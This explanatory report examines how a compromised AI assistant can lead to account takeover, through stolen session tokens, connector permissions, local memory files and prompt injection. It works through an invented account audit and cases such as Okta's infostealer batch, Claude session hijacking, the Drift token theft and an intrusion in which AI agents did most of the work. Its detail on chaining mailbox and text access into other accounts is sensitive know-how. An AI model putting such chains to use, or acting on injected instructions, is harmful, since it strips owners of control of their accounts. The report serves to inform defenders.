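# Account takeover through an AI assistant: how one compromise can become fraud, extortion or impersonation

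## What does an AI assistant hold, and how do websites decide who you are?

An AI assistant is a program built on a language model that reads a person's data and acts in their accounts. It can search a mailbox, answer messages or move files only because the services involved accept its requests as coming from the account's owner or from a program the owner has approved. Account takeover, in which someone other than the owner gains control of an existing account, depends on much the same acceptance. MDN's *Authentication*, a guide for web developers on Mozilla's documentation site, lists spending money, reading private information and dealing with other people in the account's name among the things a signed-in user can typically do. Anyone the site mistakes for the user can do them too.

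### One login, step by step

Suppose a woman opens her webmail on a new laptop and types her password. The site stores only a scrambled version of the password, so it scrambles what she typed and compares the two. A match shows that the person typing knows the password, but someone else could know it too, because people reuse passwords and type them into fake sites, and an infostealer (malware that copies saved passwords, session tokens and files from a computer) may already have collected hers. So the site asks for a second factor, an additional proof of identity such as a code, a phone prompt or a hardware key.

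Once she has passed both checks, the site needs a way to recognize her later requests, because the protocol that carries web pages has no built-in link between one request and the next. MDN's *Session management* describes the usual solution. The server generates a long random identifier, stores her signed-in state under it and sends her browser a copy. The browser keeps the copy, normally in a cookie (a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser), and attaches it to every later request. This identifier is a session token, which a site leaves with a signed-in device so that the user need not log in again.

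From then on, the site checks only the token, not the password or the code. *Session Management*, a chapter of the login rules that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for federal agencies, says a session continues as long as the user's side can show it has a secret that the site issued at login. If someone copies the token to another computer, the server finds a session that has already passed both checks and opens the mailbox. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* points out that this theft happens after login, so it bypasses the second factor, and the stolen cookies keep working even after the owner has found and removed the malware. Older NIST guidance, *B.6 Session Management*, rated session hijacking "as damaging as an authentication failure".

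The site decides how long the copy stays useful. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which includes the session chapter, recommends a fresh login at least every 30 days for accounts at its lowest level of assurance, and every 24 hours (or after an hour without activity) where it requires two factors. Commercial sites don't have to follow this, and some keep users signed in until they sign out. Long sessions are convenient for users but give a thief more time. A site can also cancel sessions itself, and MDN advises doing so when a user changes their password.

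Websites may also require a step-up check, which is a fresh proof of identity before a sensitive action such as changing a password, even when the user is already signed in. A copied token does not satisfy this check by itself, but a thief who can also read the owner's verification codes may still get through.

Some websites now limit how long a stolen session cookie works. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) acknowledge in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that software alone cannot reliably stop malware from taking cookies on any operating system, because the malware can read the same files and memory as the browser. Their design, built at Google, uses a security chip in the computer to create a private key that cannot leave the machine. The site issues only short-lived cookies and renews them only when the browser proves that it still has the key, so a cookie copied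 to another computer soon expires.

The feature became generally available in Chrome on Windows on 28 May 2026, on by default for users of Google's Workspace office suite, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in session theft where the protection is active, but they give no figure, and the measurement is Google's. Websites must also add support on their servers before their users benefit. For most accounts, a stranger who copies the ordinary cookie can probably still get into the mailbox.

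### What each second factor proves

Second factors differ a good deal in what a site can conclude from a correct answer. Several use a one-time code, which is a short-lived number sent by text or email or generated by an app.

- A code sent by text message shows that the person logging in can read messages sent to a certain phone number. That is weaker than holding the owner's phone, because a phone company can move a number to another SIM card. A SIM swap is the fraudulent transfer of a person's phone number to a SIM card that someone else controls. NIST classes text codes as a restricted method and advises sites to look for signs such as a recent SIM change before sending one.
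- A code or link sent by email shows access to a mailbox and says nothing about any device. NIST rules email out as a second factor, because a password alone may open the mailbox and because others may intercept or reroute the message on its way. Sites use it all the same, and MDN gives email as its example of a channel for one-time codes.
- An authenticator app shares a secret key with the site, and each side computes the same short number from the key and the clock. A correct code shows possession of the key. The phone company plays no part, so a SIM swap gains nothing here, but anyone who copies the key can produce the same codes elsewhere.
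- A phone prompt asks the owner to approve a login on a device she has registered. It shows that somebody tapped "yes". Attackers learned to send prompt after prompt until a tired owner approved one, and NIST no longer accepts plain approval, even when the prompt asks the owner to compare two numbers first. She now has to carry a number from one screen to the other.
- A passkey is a cryptographic login key that works only on the site it was made for and is normally unlocked by the user's own gesture, such as a fingerprint. The site sends a fresh challenge, the device signs it with a private key, and the site verifies the signature. Success shows that a device with the right key took part in this login to this site, and usually that someone able to unlock the device was there.

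The biggest difference between login methods is that passkeys resist fake login pages and typed codes do not. A fake page can ask for a code and relay it to the real site while it is still valid. NIST does not count any typed code as phishing-resistant, because typing a code does not tie it to the current login session. A passkey works only with the domain name it was created for, so a fake page receives nothing it can use, even if the owner does not notice that the page is fake.

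Any program that can read the owner's messages, including an AI assistant, can read the login codes sent in them. A passkey protects only the login itself. After login, the site issues a session token, which a thief can copy and use elsewhere unless the site binds it to the device.

### Recovery as a second way in

People lose phones and forget passwords, so a service needs a way to let owners back in when they cannot log in. Account recovery accepts different proof of identity from a normal login, so an account is only as hard to enter as the easier of the two. NIST recognises four recovery methods: a code the user saved at sign-up, preferably on paper; a code sent to a recovery address on file; a code sent to a trusted friend or relative; and a repeat of the original identity check.

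NIST's standard bars email as a second factor but permits it for account recovery. A recovery code sent by email can stay valid for up to 24 hours, compared with 10 minutes for one sent by text. A single code is enough for an account that has never gone through an identity check. If the account uses two factors, NIST requires two codes obtained by different methods, one code together with a factor the owner still has, or a new identity check. Commercial sites don't have to follow these rules. The most familiar form of email recovery is the reset link sent after someone clicks "forgot password".

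NIST also requires a notice to the owner after every recovery. If the only address on file is the one that received the code, the notice must go by post as well, presumably because whoever intercepted the code could delete the warning. Access to an ordinary email account can therefore give someone access to many accounts unrelated to email.

### Three kinds of assistant

How much of all this an assistant holds depends on how its makers built it and where it runs.

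The most familiar kind of assistant is a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers and reaches the user's data through connectors, which are standing permissions to reach other services, such as mail or a calendar. To set up a connector for Gmail, the user signs in with Google and approves a list of permissions, and Google then issues the chatbot company an access token. The company never receives the password or the second factor. But the token can stay valid long after the user has closed the window, and NIST tells services not to treat it as a sign that the user is present.

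AI assistants can hold broad permissions over a user's email and files. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can search and read a user's Gmail, open attachments, and send, reply to and forward messages. In Google Drive, it can share files, move them and put them in the trash. By default, it asks for approval before each of these actions. In Auto mode, it can act without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss some risky actions. OpenAI requests a Gmail permission named "modify" for ChatGPT and lets eligible users set up tasks that start automatically when new mail arrives. *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (Notebookcheck, 2026) reports that users have been able to connect several Google accounts at once since 28 August 2026, so ChatGPT can have access to both a personal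 and a work mailbox.

None of these permissions mentions login codes, but an assistant that can read the mailbox can also read any code or reset link in it.

The user can revoke a connector's access at any time from the chatbot's settings or the Google account. OpenAI notes that disconnecting an app does not delete existing chats or saved memories, so material the assistant has already fetched may remain there. The chatbot account also has its own session token, and a thief who copies it may gain access to whatever the connectors can access.

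A second kind of assistant works inside the user's own browser, clicking and typing on pages where she is already signed in. It needs no connector and may never see a password or a token, because the browser attaches the session token to each request, whoever made the click. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, argues that such assistants bypass the controls that services apply to programs. With a connector, Google can let a program read the user's calendar but not her mail. A website visited through the browser treats the assistant as the signed-in user and has no comparable way to limit its access. Binding the session to the device does not help, because the assistant's requests come from that device. In practice, the assistant can use every account open in the browser until a site demands a step-up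 check that it cannot complete.

South wants assistants to stop acting as indistinguishable copies of their users and to use delegated access, a limited, revocable permission issued to an assistant under its own name in place of the user's credentials. A connector is revocable and replaces the password, but the access it grants may not be very limited, and recipients of messages sent through it see the user's name.

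The third kind runs on the owner's own computer. The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source program that people talk to through ordinary chat apps. It stores its credentials on the owner's disk rather than on a company's server. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* tells owners to assume that anything in the program's folder may contain secrets or private data. It lists login credentials for chat services such as WhatsApp, access tokens for connected services and the longer-lived tokens that renew them, logins for the language model, and transcripts of past sessions. The transcripts can include private messages, file contents and passwords that the owner pasted into the chat. Memory files add a running plain-text record of the owner's preferences, decisions and daily business.

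OpenClaw acknowledges that any program that can read the owner's files can read these transcripts. It recommends strict file permissions, disk encryption and a separate user account on a shared machine. Where a company shares one assistant, it advises against signing the assistant in to anyone's personal Google or Apple account. These measures help against a stolen laptop or a curious colleague, but disk encryption does little against an infostealer that copies files while the owner is logged in.

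An attacker can also exploit an assistant without stealing anything from it. In prompt injection, the attacker places text in a page, email or file, and the assistant treats it as an instruction from its user. The assistant then misuses access that it holds legitimately. Prompt injection can affect any of these designs, because all of them read material that strangers wrote.

### Losses that stay in one account and losses that spread

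Identity-level harm is a working term for the harm someone can do by acting as another person across many services, not only in one account. By contrast, a stranger who copies the session token for a music subscription can play songs at the owner's expense and spoil her playlists. If she used the password nowhere else, she can end the harm by signing out all devices and choosing a new password.

If the same stranger gets into her mailbox, he can find out from old receipts where she shops, request a password reset link from a store that keeps her card on file, delete the notice and place an order. He can also read her recent messages to her brother and email him from her real address, in her name, to ask for a loan. When she notices and cancels the mailbox session, he still has access to her store account because the store gave him a separate session. She has to find and recover each account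 he entered separately, and her brother may already have sent the money.

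## Why can one compromised assistant put a person's other accounts at risk?

The stranger with access to the woman's email used a reset link to get into her store account, and he could get into her accounts on most other websites the same way. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) finds that banks, shops and social networks widely use emailed and texted codes, especially to verify accounts and reset passwords.

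In *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications* (2020), Li, Chen and colleagues examined the recovery rules of 239 of the world's busiest websites. At 89.1% of them, access to the registered mailbox was enough to reset the password. An intruder could then take over the account at fewer sites, 81.1%, because some also ask for a username the intruder may not know and others block unusual logins.

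In a smaller, newer study, *The 2FA Illusion*, Wang, Arora and Reiter tested 50 major sites between August and October 2024, recording what each one asked for at login and after a forgotten password. Without a second factor, someone who could read only the owner's email could open accounts at 44 of 49 sites, and someone who could read only the owner's texts could open them at 31. With a second factor turned on, which 33 sites allowed, those numbers fell to 6 and 9.

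A second factor helps a good deal against someone who can read one channel, but much less against someone who can read two. By a tally of the rules that Wang and colleagues list, access to email and texts is enough to get into accounts at 25 of the 33 sites, and adding codes from an authenticator app is enough at all 33. An assistant with access to a person's email and texts can read both channels.

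Someone with only one factor can also get into some accounts that use two. If a site asks for a password and a texted code at login, and lets users reset a forgotten password with a texted code, anyone who reads the texts can set a new password and then enter the code. Wang and colleagues found that 12 of 33 sites let someone in with a single factor other than a passkey, even with the second factor turned on.

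### Accounts as a graph

Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, studied these links with the account access graph, a model Hammann had introduced with Radomirović, Sasse and Basin in 2019. Every account, device, password and key is a point in the graph, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first helps to open the second. Arrows of the same colour show things that are needed together, like a password and a code, while arrows of different colours show alternatives, like a normal login and a reset link.

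The researchers say an account has a backdoor if an attacker can get in by a recovery method but not by the normal login. If the owner uses a weakly protected account to sign in to other accounts, those accounts have the same backdoor.

Hammann and colleagues interviewed 20 people and drew a graph of how each person's accounts and devices were linked. The graphs had between 30 and 59 points, although nobody had to list every account. In 14 of them, the most important point was a device, usually the phone. Seven people had loops, such as two mailboxes that were each other's recovery address, so anyone who got into one could get into the other. Many participants had not noticed these links, and one said that "everything is almost accessible if they have your phone". The participants were mostly young and partly recruited on university campuses, so the study can't show how common loops are among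 the general public.

Accounts also expose information that other services accept as proof of identity. The dependency graph in *SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021) therefore records the proofs each account requires and the information it contains, such as a real name, identity number, bank card number or the names of acquaintances.

For an assistant, the model comes down to a short calculation:

1. For each account, write down every set of proofs that opens it. Any one set will do, but it must be complete.
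2. Start with the proofs that the assistant can reach.
3. Add every account for which one complete set is within reach.
4. Add the proofs that those accounts yield, and go back to step 3. Stop when a round adds nothing.

If R is the set of proofs an attacker can reach, the attacker can open an account when R contains every proof in one of the sets that account accepts. R then grows by whatever that account yields. Because R never shrinks and the number of accounts is finite, the calculation always ends, and it gives the same result in whatever order one checks the accounts.

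### An audit of ten invented accounts

Suppose the woman has ten accounts and wants to know how many an intruder could take over through her assistant. The accounts and their rules are invented, so the totals are only illustrative.

In the table, "mail" means codes and links sent to her main mailbox, "text" means codes sent to her phone number, and "app" means codes from her authenticator app. "Sign-in" means the button that logs her in to another site with her main email account. The assistant does not know her passwords, so the table lists only ways to get in without them.

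| Account | Proofs that open it | Proofs it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Main email account | text | mail, sign-in |
| Old email account | mail | old mail |
| Phone account | mail + text | text |
| Bank | mail + text | none |
| Online store | mail | none |
| Social network | old mail | none |
| File storage | mail + app | none |
| Travel site | sign-in | none |
| Tax portal | text + app | none |
| Work account | hardware key | none |

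If the assistant can read only a person's calendar, an attacker who takes it over doesn't get the proofs of identity needed to open her other accounts. The calendar may still help the attacker impersonate her, since it shows where she will be and whom she is meeting.

If an intruder compromises an assistant that reads her email, three of her other accounts are exposed. The intruder can get into her store account and her old email account immediately. The old mailbox then gives access to her social network account, which she registered years ago under that address. Her main email account does not count as taken over at this stage, because the intruder can read the mail but cannot change the password. Hammann and colleagues make the same distinction between an open mail session and full access to the account.

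Access to her text messages brings the total to seven. The main email account accepts a texted code for recovery, so the intruder can now lock her out of it. The bank and phone accounts each require an emailed link and a texted code, and the intruder can get both. The intruder can then use the main email account to log in to the travel site through its sign-in button.

Access to her login codes as well, for example through a password manager that also generates her authenticator codes, opens the file storage and the tax portal. That brings the total to nine accounts and leaves only the work account out of reach.

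Suppose the person's main email, bank and phone accounts each require a passkey for both login and recovery, and the assistant cannot use any of these passkeys.

| What the assistant can see | Accounts at risk | Accounts at risk with three passkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar only | 0 | 0 |
| Email | 3 | 3 |
| Email and texts | 7 | 3 |
| Email, texts and login codes | 9 | 5 |

If the assistant can read both texts and email, three passkeys put four accounts out of the attacker's reach, because the travel site depended on the main email account. If it can read only email, the passkeys don't help, because the assistant already has permission to read the mail and can still see the store's reset link.

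If the phone company let customers sign in with only an emailed link, an intruder with email access could enter the phone account and might be able to arrange a SIM swap. A successful swap would give the intruder the person's texts, and the number of accounts reachable from email alone would rise from three to seven. Adding a passkey to just the phone account would bring it back to three.

The passkey column shows a better situation than exists on the web today. Wang and colleagues found no site that relied solely on passkeys. Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026), in *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, scanned the 100,000 most popular websites and detected passkey support at 20% of the top 100 and at 6.9% of the sites ranked between 50,000 and 100,000. The major services mostly offer passkeys alongside passwords and older second factors. Much of the support is also indirect, through a button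 such as "Sign in with Google", which makes the account behind the button even more important.

Workplaces are in a similar position. According to the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys Global Consumer and Workforce Report* (2026), 57% of organisations that have introduced passkeys still rely on phishable methods for their main daily sign-in. The alliance promotes passkeys, so it has little reason to understate their use. Sites must also protect passkey registration. *The State of Passkeys*, a study of 872 websites, found major differences in how sites let users add or delete passkeys.

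Removing links between accounts can also lock out their owner. Radomirović notes in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* that some combinations of links have enabled takeovers, while the absence of others has left people unable to reach important accounts and cryptocurrency wallets.

Few people could fill in such a table from memory. *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs*, a master's thesis at ETH Zurich, proposes building an account access graph automatically from a person's data exports and email archive, which would make the audit practical. An intruder who can search the mailbox may also be able to work out much of the same graph from old welcome messages and receipts.

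### The Honan case

The best-known early example of such a chain happened to Mat Honan, a writer at the technology magazine Wired, on 3 August 2012. The attackers wanted his three-character Twitter name. In *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking*, Honan (2012) says they went from his Amazon account to his Apple account, then to Gmail, and then to Twitter.

The caller could not answer Honan's security questions, but Apple's telephone support issued a temporary password after the caller gave a billing address and the last four digits of a payment card. The address was public, and the digits came from Amazon, which considered them harmless enough to display. In the model's terms, the digits from Amazon were a proof that helped open the Apple account.

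Honan had set his Apple mailbox as the recovery address for Gmail, so access to the Apple account let the attackers reset his Google password, and access to Gmail let them reset his Twitter password. They called Apple at 4:33 in the afternoon, had reset the Google password by 4:54 and reset the Twitter password at 5:02. By 5:05 they had remotely erased his phone, tablet and laptop, apparently to stop him getting back in, and around the same time they deleted his Google account. They then posted racist and homophobic messages in his name.

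In an interview Alabama Public Radio (2012) carried six days after the attack, Honan said he had recovered the Google account. He had not recovered any data from the laptop, including a year and a half of photographs of his daughter.

Apple told Wired that its staff had not fully followed its own policies and that it was reviewing its reset procedures. Honan disputed the claim about staff, because Apple's support staff had twice told him that the address and the digits were all they needed. Wired repeated the method on another account three days after the attack. Honan also blamed himself for linking the accounts and thought a second factor on Gmail might have prevented the attack.

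No assistant was involved, and the attackers had to get past the support staff of two companies before they could read any of his mail. Someone in control of an assistant connected to the Apple mailbox would have had access to the mail from the start, and would have needed only a password reset link to get into his Gmail account.

### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that each proof is always sufficient, but real services are often stricter. Many compare the location, browser and time of a login with the owner's habits, and ask for more proof or block the login if it looks unusual. Wang and colleagues left these checks out of their study because sites keep the details secret. The lower takeover figure that Li and colleagues report partly reflects these checks. The checks may detect little when an intruder works through an assistant in the owner's own browser.

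The model also leaves out time. A bank that waits a day before accepting a new phone number gives the owner a chance to object, but in the model the account opens immediately. Alerts may shorten an attack if, as Wang and colleagues advise, they are sent through a different channel from the codes. In Honan's case, the attackers moved Apple's reset email to the trash as soon as it reached his mailbox.

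Other omissions make the totals too low. The model leaves out stolen session tokens and support staff who make exceptions. It also leaves out what a password manager or a note in the mailbox might reveal, unless the person who draws up the table includes it. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) scores real users' accounts with the same kind of graph. The researchers could not examine every recovery mailbox, so they filled that gap by giving all of them the lowest security score.

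The audit also starts with an intruder already in control of the assistant. Researchers have tested separately, in demonstrations on AI browsers, whether an intruder can gain that control. The audit counts every account equally, although a bank account is worth far more to a criminal than a travel site account.

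## How often are login sessions stolen, and are assistants among the targets?

The audit of ten invented accounts assumed an intruder already controlled the assistant. One simple way to get that control is to copy the owner's session token. Nobody publishes a reliable rate for this theft, because security companies count what criminals sell or give away, AI companies count accounts with unusual activity, and neither can see sessions that thieves copied but never used.

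### One batch of stolen logins

Okta, which sells login systems to businesses, has published a detailed count of stolen login sessions that includes AI services. Infostealers collect so much data that sellers release some of it free to attract subscribers. Okta analysed one free batch, posted on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026, which held 7 gigabytes of data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. It searched the batch for the cookies that certain companies set after login, then counted how many had not yet expired on the day of the release.

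| Provider | Machines | Distinct tokens | Unexpired on 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4,144 | 9,829 | 9,213 |
| Microsoft | 1,753 | 2,491 | 1,763 |
| Anthropic | 404 | 561 | 164 |
| Amazon | 245 | 349 | 254 |
| Gamma | 154 | 160 | 131 |
| Notion | 86 | 90 | 79 |
| Character.ai | 34 | 38 | 31 |
| Cursor | 26 | 32 | 16 |
| Poe | 26 | 28 | 25 |
| Pika AI | 20 | 20 | 17 |

Google, Microsoft and Amazon each use one login for all their services, so their rows include people who have never opened an AI product, such as Amazon shoppers. Okta's conclusion that AI-related session tokens turned up on most of the infected machines is true only if every Google login counts as AI-related. Google tokens were on 71% of the machines and Anthropic tokens on 7%. None of the smaller AI services reached 3%.

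OpenAI has no row because most of its login tokens use a different, encrypted format. Okta counted 2,937 tokens in that format, most of them OpenAI's, and another 555 in a readable format that probably belonged to AI services. It says 1,843 tokens in the two formats had not expired. It doesn't say how many machines they came from, so we can't tell from the study whether thieves got more ChatGPT sessions than Claude sessions.

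Of the 44,791 readable tokens in the batch, across AI and other services, 17.7% contained a name, phone number or email address in plain text, and cancelling a session does not undo that exposure.

Okta also looked for API keys, which are secret strings that let a program use a paid service at the owner's expense. It reports finding 24 that were still valid, for Google's Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. These are far fewer than the thousands of tokens, but they are firmer evidence, because Okta judged whether the tokens were valid only by their expiry dates.

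An unexpired token may no longer work. The date on a cookie tells the browser when to discard it, but the website can cancel the session earlier. The owner may have signed out since the theft. An employer may have found the stolen data and locked the account, or may accept logins only from its own network. Okta mentions both of these employer measures and does not report trying any of the tokens. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, a shorter article for Okta, calls them "valid, unexpired session tokens", but the study did not establish that they still worked.

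Among the stolen tokens, 94% of Google's were unexpired, compared with 29% of Anthropic's. This gap probably has more to do with how long each company lets a session run than with what thieves prefer. It may also depend on how old the thefts were, but Okta gives no breakdown by age.

One batch cannot give a rate either. A seller chose it as a free sample and has good reason to keep the most valuable logins for paying customers. Okta also sells a service that detects hijacked sessions, so it gains when companies worry about them. Still, it published its counts for each provider, and they are good evidence that ordinary infostealers collect AI logins along with everything else.

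Broader fraud statistics don't isolate session theft either. PYMNTS's *Gift Card Loophole Gives Hackers a New Way to Cash Out* attributes 71% of fraud incidents and losses at US financial institutions to unauthorized-party schemes, and names credential theft and account takeover as the drivers. That total would include fraud committed with a copied session as well as fraud committed with a guessed password.

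Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of an extortion group called ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and copied more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic knows about the theft because the intruders were using Claude, so the case can't show how common such thefts are.

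### What thieves want from an assistant account

In late August 2026, Anthropic began emailing Claude users whose accounts showed signs of hijacking. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts* reproduces much of the notice from a copy that a recipient posted on Reddit. Someone had used common infostealers to copy Claude login sessions from people's computers and was using up the victims' paid allowance, activity that Anthropic is unusually well placed to see. Users might have noticed their usage limits refill and then drain while they were away.

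A second factor could not stop the thieves, because a copied session is already logged in. Anthropic said it had no reason to connect the malware with Claude, and that phones and tablets did not appear to be involved. The published text does not include the number of accounts the thieves entered.

Anthropic signed the affected users out, which cancelled the copied sessions, and removed their saved payment cards. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, the company also refunded unauthorized charges. It told users to clean their computers first, because any remaining malware could copy the new session when they logged back in.

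The recipient who posted the email had downloaded a pirated game containing an infostealer, which stole browser passwords and cookies for many services. The attempt to misuse that person's Claude account failed, according to *Anthropic Links Claude Session Theft to Infostealer Malware* (2026), an article by SOCRadar, which sells monitoring for stolen data.

Anthropic thinks the malware collected Claude sessions along with everything else, and that someone later picked them out of the stolen data. Okta found software that can sort stolen data this way and has an option for choosing AI services. So the infection was probably indiscriminate, and the interest in assistants came afterwards.

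That interest is mostly commercial. In September, Anthropic described brokers who sell stolen API keys and sessions to unofficial resellers, who use up one account after another. A thief can also run his own work at the victim's expense, and the activity appears to come from the victim. One politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers, not from its own systems. It has an interest in saying so, although Okta's batch also came from customers' computers.

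The bills can be large. Kirk reports that a software architect found a charge of $25,000 in April 2026 and that another organisation lost nearly $1 million. Okta reports that a testing company lost $600,000 in AI credits through a stolen key. Unofficial sellers offer access at 70% to 90% below the normal price, though not all of that access is stolen. One seller Kirk describes had nearly 900 active users and ran on free promotional credits from Amazon.

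Criminals also use assistants as bait. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap "Claude" access, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and used its software to steal their Anthropic logins for resale. In July 2026 a fake Claude installer reached people through search advertisements and a page on Claude's own website. The security company Huntress counted roughly 7,100 downloads and at least 29 compromised organisations before Anthropic removed the page, according to PYMNTS's *Hackers Target Claude Accounts With Malware That Steals Login Sessions*, which took the figures from another news site. The malware could copy cookies from any site, so victims could also lose login sessions for their other accounts.

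### Conversations and memory files

Some thefts took people's conversations with their assistants without taking over their accounts. In December 2025 researchers found two Chrome extensions that offered a chatbot sidebar and secretly copied users' conversations with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and other chatbots. About every 30 minutes the extensions sent the full text to outside servers, along with the addresses of the pages users had open. Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026), a note by a law firm, reports 600,000 downloads of one extension and 300,000 of the other.

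The extensions asked for permission only to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable data". Google's checks also failed, since the larger extension carried the "Featured" badge that Google awards in its extension store. Neither extension is still in the store. The 900,000 downloads are an upper limit on the number of people affected, and the true number is probably well below that, because one person can install an extension twice or never use it. Mishcon de Reya warns that criminals could use the conversations for targeted phishing, but does not report any cases.

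OpenClaw, the assistant that keeps its credentials and memory on the owner's disk, offers a thief more in one place. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that sells data about infostealer infections, reported a computer from which malware had taken an OpenClaw user's files. They included:

- a settings file with the owner's email address and a token for connecting to the assistant;
- the private key that identified the owner's device to the program;
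- files describing how the assistant should behave and what it remembered.

The malware collected OpenClaw's folder as part of a general search for certain file extensions and folder names, without targeting the assistant specifically.

Hudson Rock said, based on an assessment by its own AI system, that the stolen files could allow a "total compromise" of the victim's digital identity, but it did not see anyone use them. The connection token would let a stranger reach the assistant from outside only if the owner had left it open to the internet. Hudson Rock also inferred that the memory files held private messages and calendar events, partly from an instruction that the assistant be bold about reading and organizing, but it did not publish their contents. The case proves that a criminal obtained the files, while the other concerns are reasonable but unproven.

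Hudson Rock predicted that malware developers would soon write code to target assistants. By August, Okta reported that newer infostealers look specifically for AI tools' settings files and for keys in the formats Anthropic and OpenAI use.

### The Drift theft

In all these cases the thief needed something on the victim's own computer, but the main company-level case so far, that of Drift, involved no infected customer computers. Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. For this it had standing access to those companies' other systems, chiefly their Salesforce databases, which keep records of clients, sales and support requests. This is the same kind of permission that a connector gives a personal assistant, though Drift is not one.

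According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the security firm Mandiant found that an intruder had access to a code-storage account belonging to Salesloft, Drift's owner, between March and June 2025. The intruder later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the access tokens that Drift held for its customers. Salesloft's early statements did not explain how the intruder first got into the account.

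Google's advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used those tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce databases. The intruder then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys, and Google judged that collecting these was the main purpose. Support records often contain such secrets because customers paste them into requests for help.

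Some customers had also connected Drift to their email. On 9 August the intruder used the tokens from those connections to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call a "very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens opened only the mailboxes that someone had specifically connected, and the intruder did not use the owners' passwords or second factors. This is the clearest recorded example of a thief reaching mailboxes through a chat tool's stored permissions.

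Google told The Hacker News (2025) that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. In September The Hacker News reported that 22 had confirmed an impact. Companies blurred this difference when they repeated the figures. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programs for reporting security flaws, described itself as one of more than 700 companies "impacted". Elastic, a software company, had received no notice that it was affected, but it checked and found that its Salesforce data was safe and that the Drift connection had exposed one email account.

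Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, and Google later cancelled the email tokens and switched off the connection to Workspace. Salesloft says it has since replaced customer and internal credentials, improved its logging, strengthened logins for privileged staff, shortened internal sessions and cut permissions to the minimum each job needs. Until then, a customer could have lost its data without making any mistake of its own, because Drift held tokens that worked from anywhere.

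### What the assistant adds on an infected computer

When malware is already on someone's laptop, the assistant's session may add little to what a thief can take. In Okta's batch, 4,144 machines had Google tokens and 404 had Anthropic tokens, which suggests that a thief who gets the assistant's session often gets the mailbox too. Okta does not say how many machines had both, and in principle all 404 could be among the 1,727 with no Google token. If machines with Anthropic tokens were as likely as the rest to have Google tokens, about 285 of the 404 would have had both. The true figure may well be higher, since Claude accepts a Google login.

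A thief with a working Google session can usually read the owner's email directly. In the invented audit, that access alone puts three more accounts at risk, with or without an assistant. Saved passwords add to the risk because they let the thief into some sites that ask for both a password and an emailed code.

A stolen assistant session matters more when the assistant can reach something the infected computer can't. Suppose a woman reads her work email only on a locked-down office laptop but has connected that mailbox to her chatbot. A thief who copies the chatbot session from her home computer may be able to search her work mail. Claude's approval prompts may not stop him, because they go to whoever is using the session. If she signs out of her email everywhere but forgets the chatbot, he may still have access to her mail through the connector.

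Google has begun tying its session cookies to the user's device. If a chatbot company doesn't do the same, stealing a chatbot session could become an easier way into a connected Gmail account than stealing a Google session. None of these companies reports having seen this.

An assistant's memory file may list its owner's family, plans and habits on one page, whereas a thief with access to a mailbox would have to search years of email for the same details. The file would help someone impersonate the owner, although Hudson Rock's single case documents only the theft of such files.

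### Harm traced to a person

The public cases of harm to named or identifiable people are mostly small purchases. *Session Hijacked, Bank Account Drained* is the most detailed report, written by the victim, a pseudonymous blogger called cyborghound who appears to live in the Netherlands. On 17 April 2026 someone used cyborghound's Claude account to buy three gift subscriptions within two minutes, for $341.12 in total. Other accounts redeemed them at once. Cyborghound found out about an hour and a half later, when a shop declined the card.

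The laptop was closed at the time, according to its system logs. Google's security log showed a session on a Windows computer, and cyborghound doesn't own one. So the intruder had probably entered the Google account as well as the Claude account, though it's unclear from the post which came first or how the theft happened. By cyborghound's account, Claude's website didn't require fresh proof of identity before charging the card. Requiring it might have stopped all three purchases.

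According to a bug report that Cyborghound also cites, the tokens used by Anthropic's coding tool kept working for days after the user chose to log out everywhere. In its August notice, Anthropic told users that signing out had made the stolen copies useless. It's unclear whether the company had fixed the bug by then or the notice covered a different kind of token.

A week after the Claude purchases, someone used Klarna, a service that lets shoppers pay later, to buy gift cards in cyborghound's name. Of the cases on record, this comes closest to identity fraud following the theft of an assistant account. But the post gives no evidence that the two frauds had the same source. If an infostealer was responsible, it could have collected the details used in both frauds without anyone taking them from the assistant.

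Other victims described similar charges to the Guardian, according to PYMNTS. One paid €216 three times, and two others paid €225 each. Anthropic told the newspaper that there was no evidence the card details had come from its systems, and that it was cancelling fraudulent subscriptions, issuing refunds and adding protections. It is hard to tell from these reports alone whether the thieves had hijacked Claude accounts or only had stolen card numbers.

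None of these reports describes a thief using a person's assistant to read her mail, get into her bank or write to her family. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because the bank would receive a correct code and the victim might never learn where the thief had read it.

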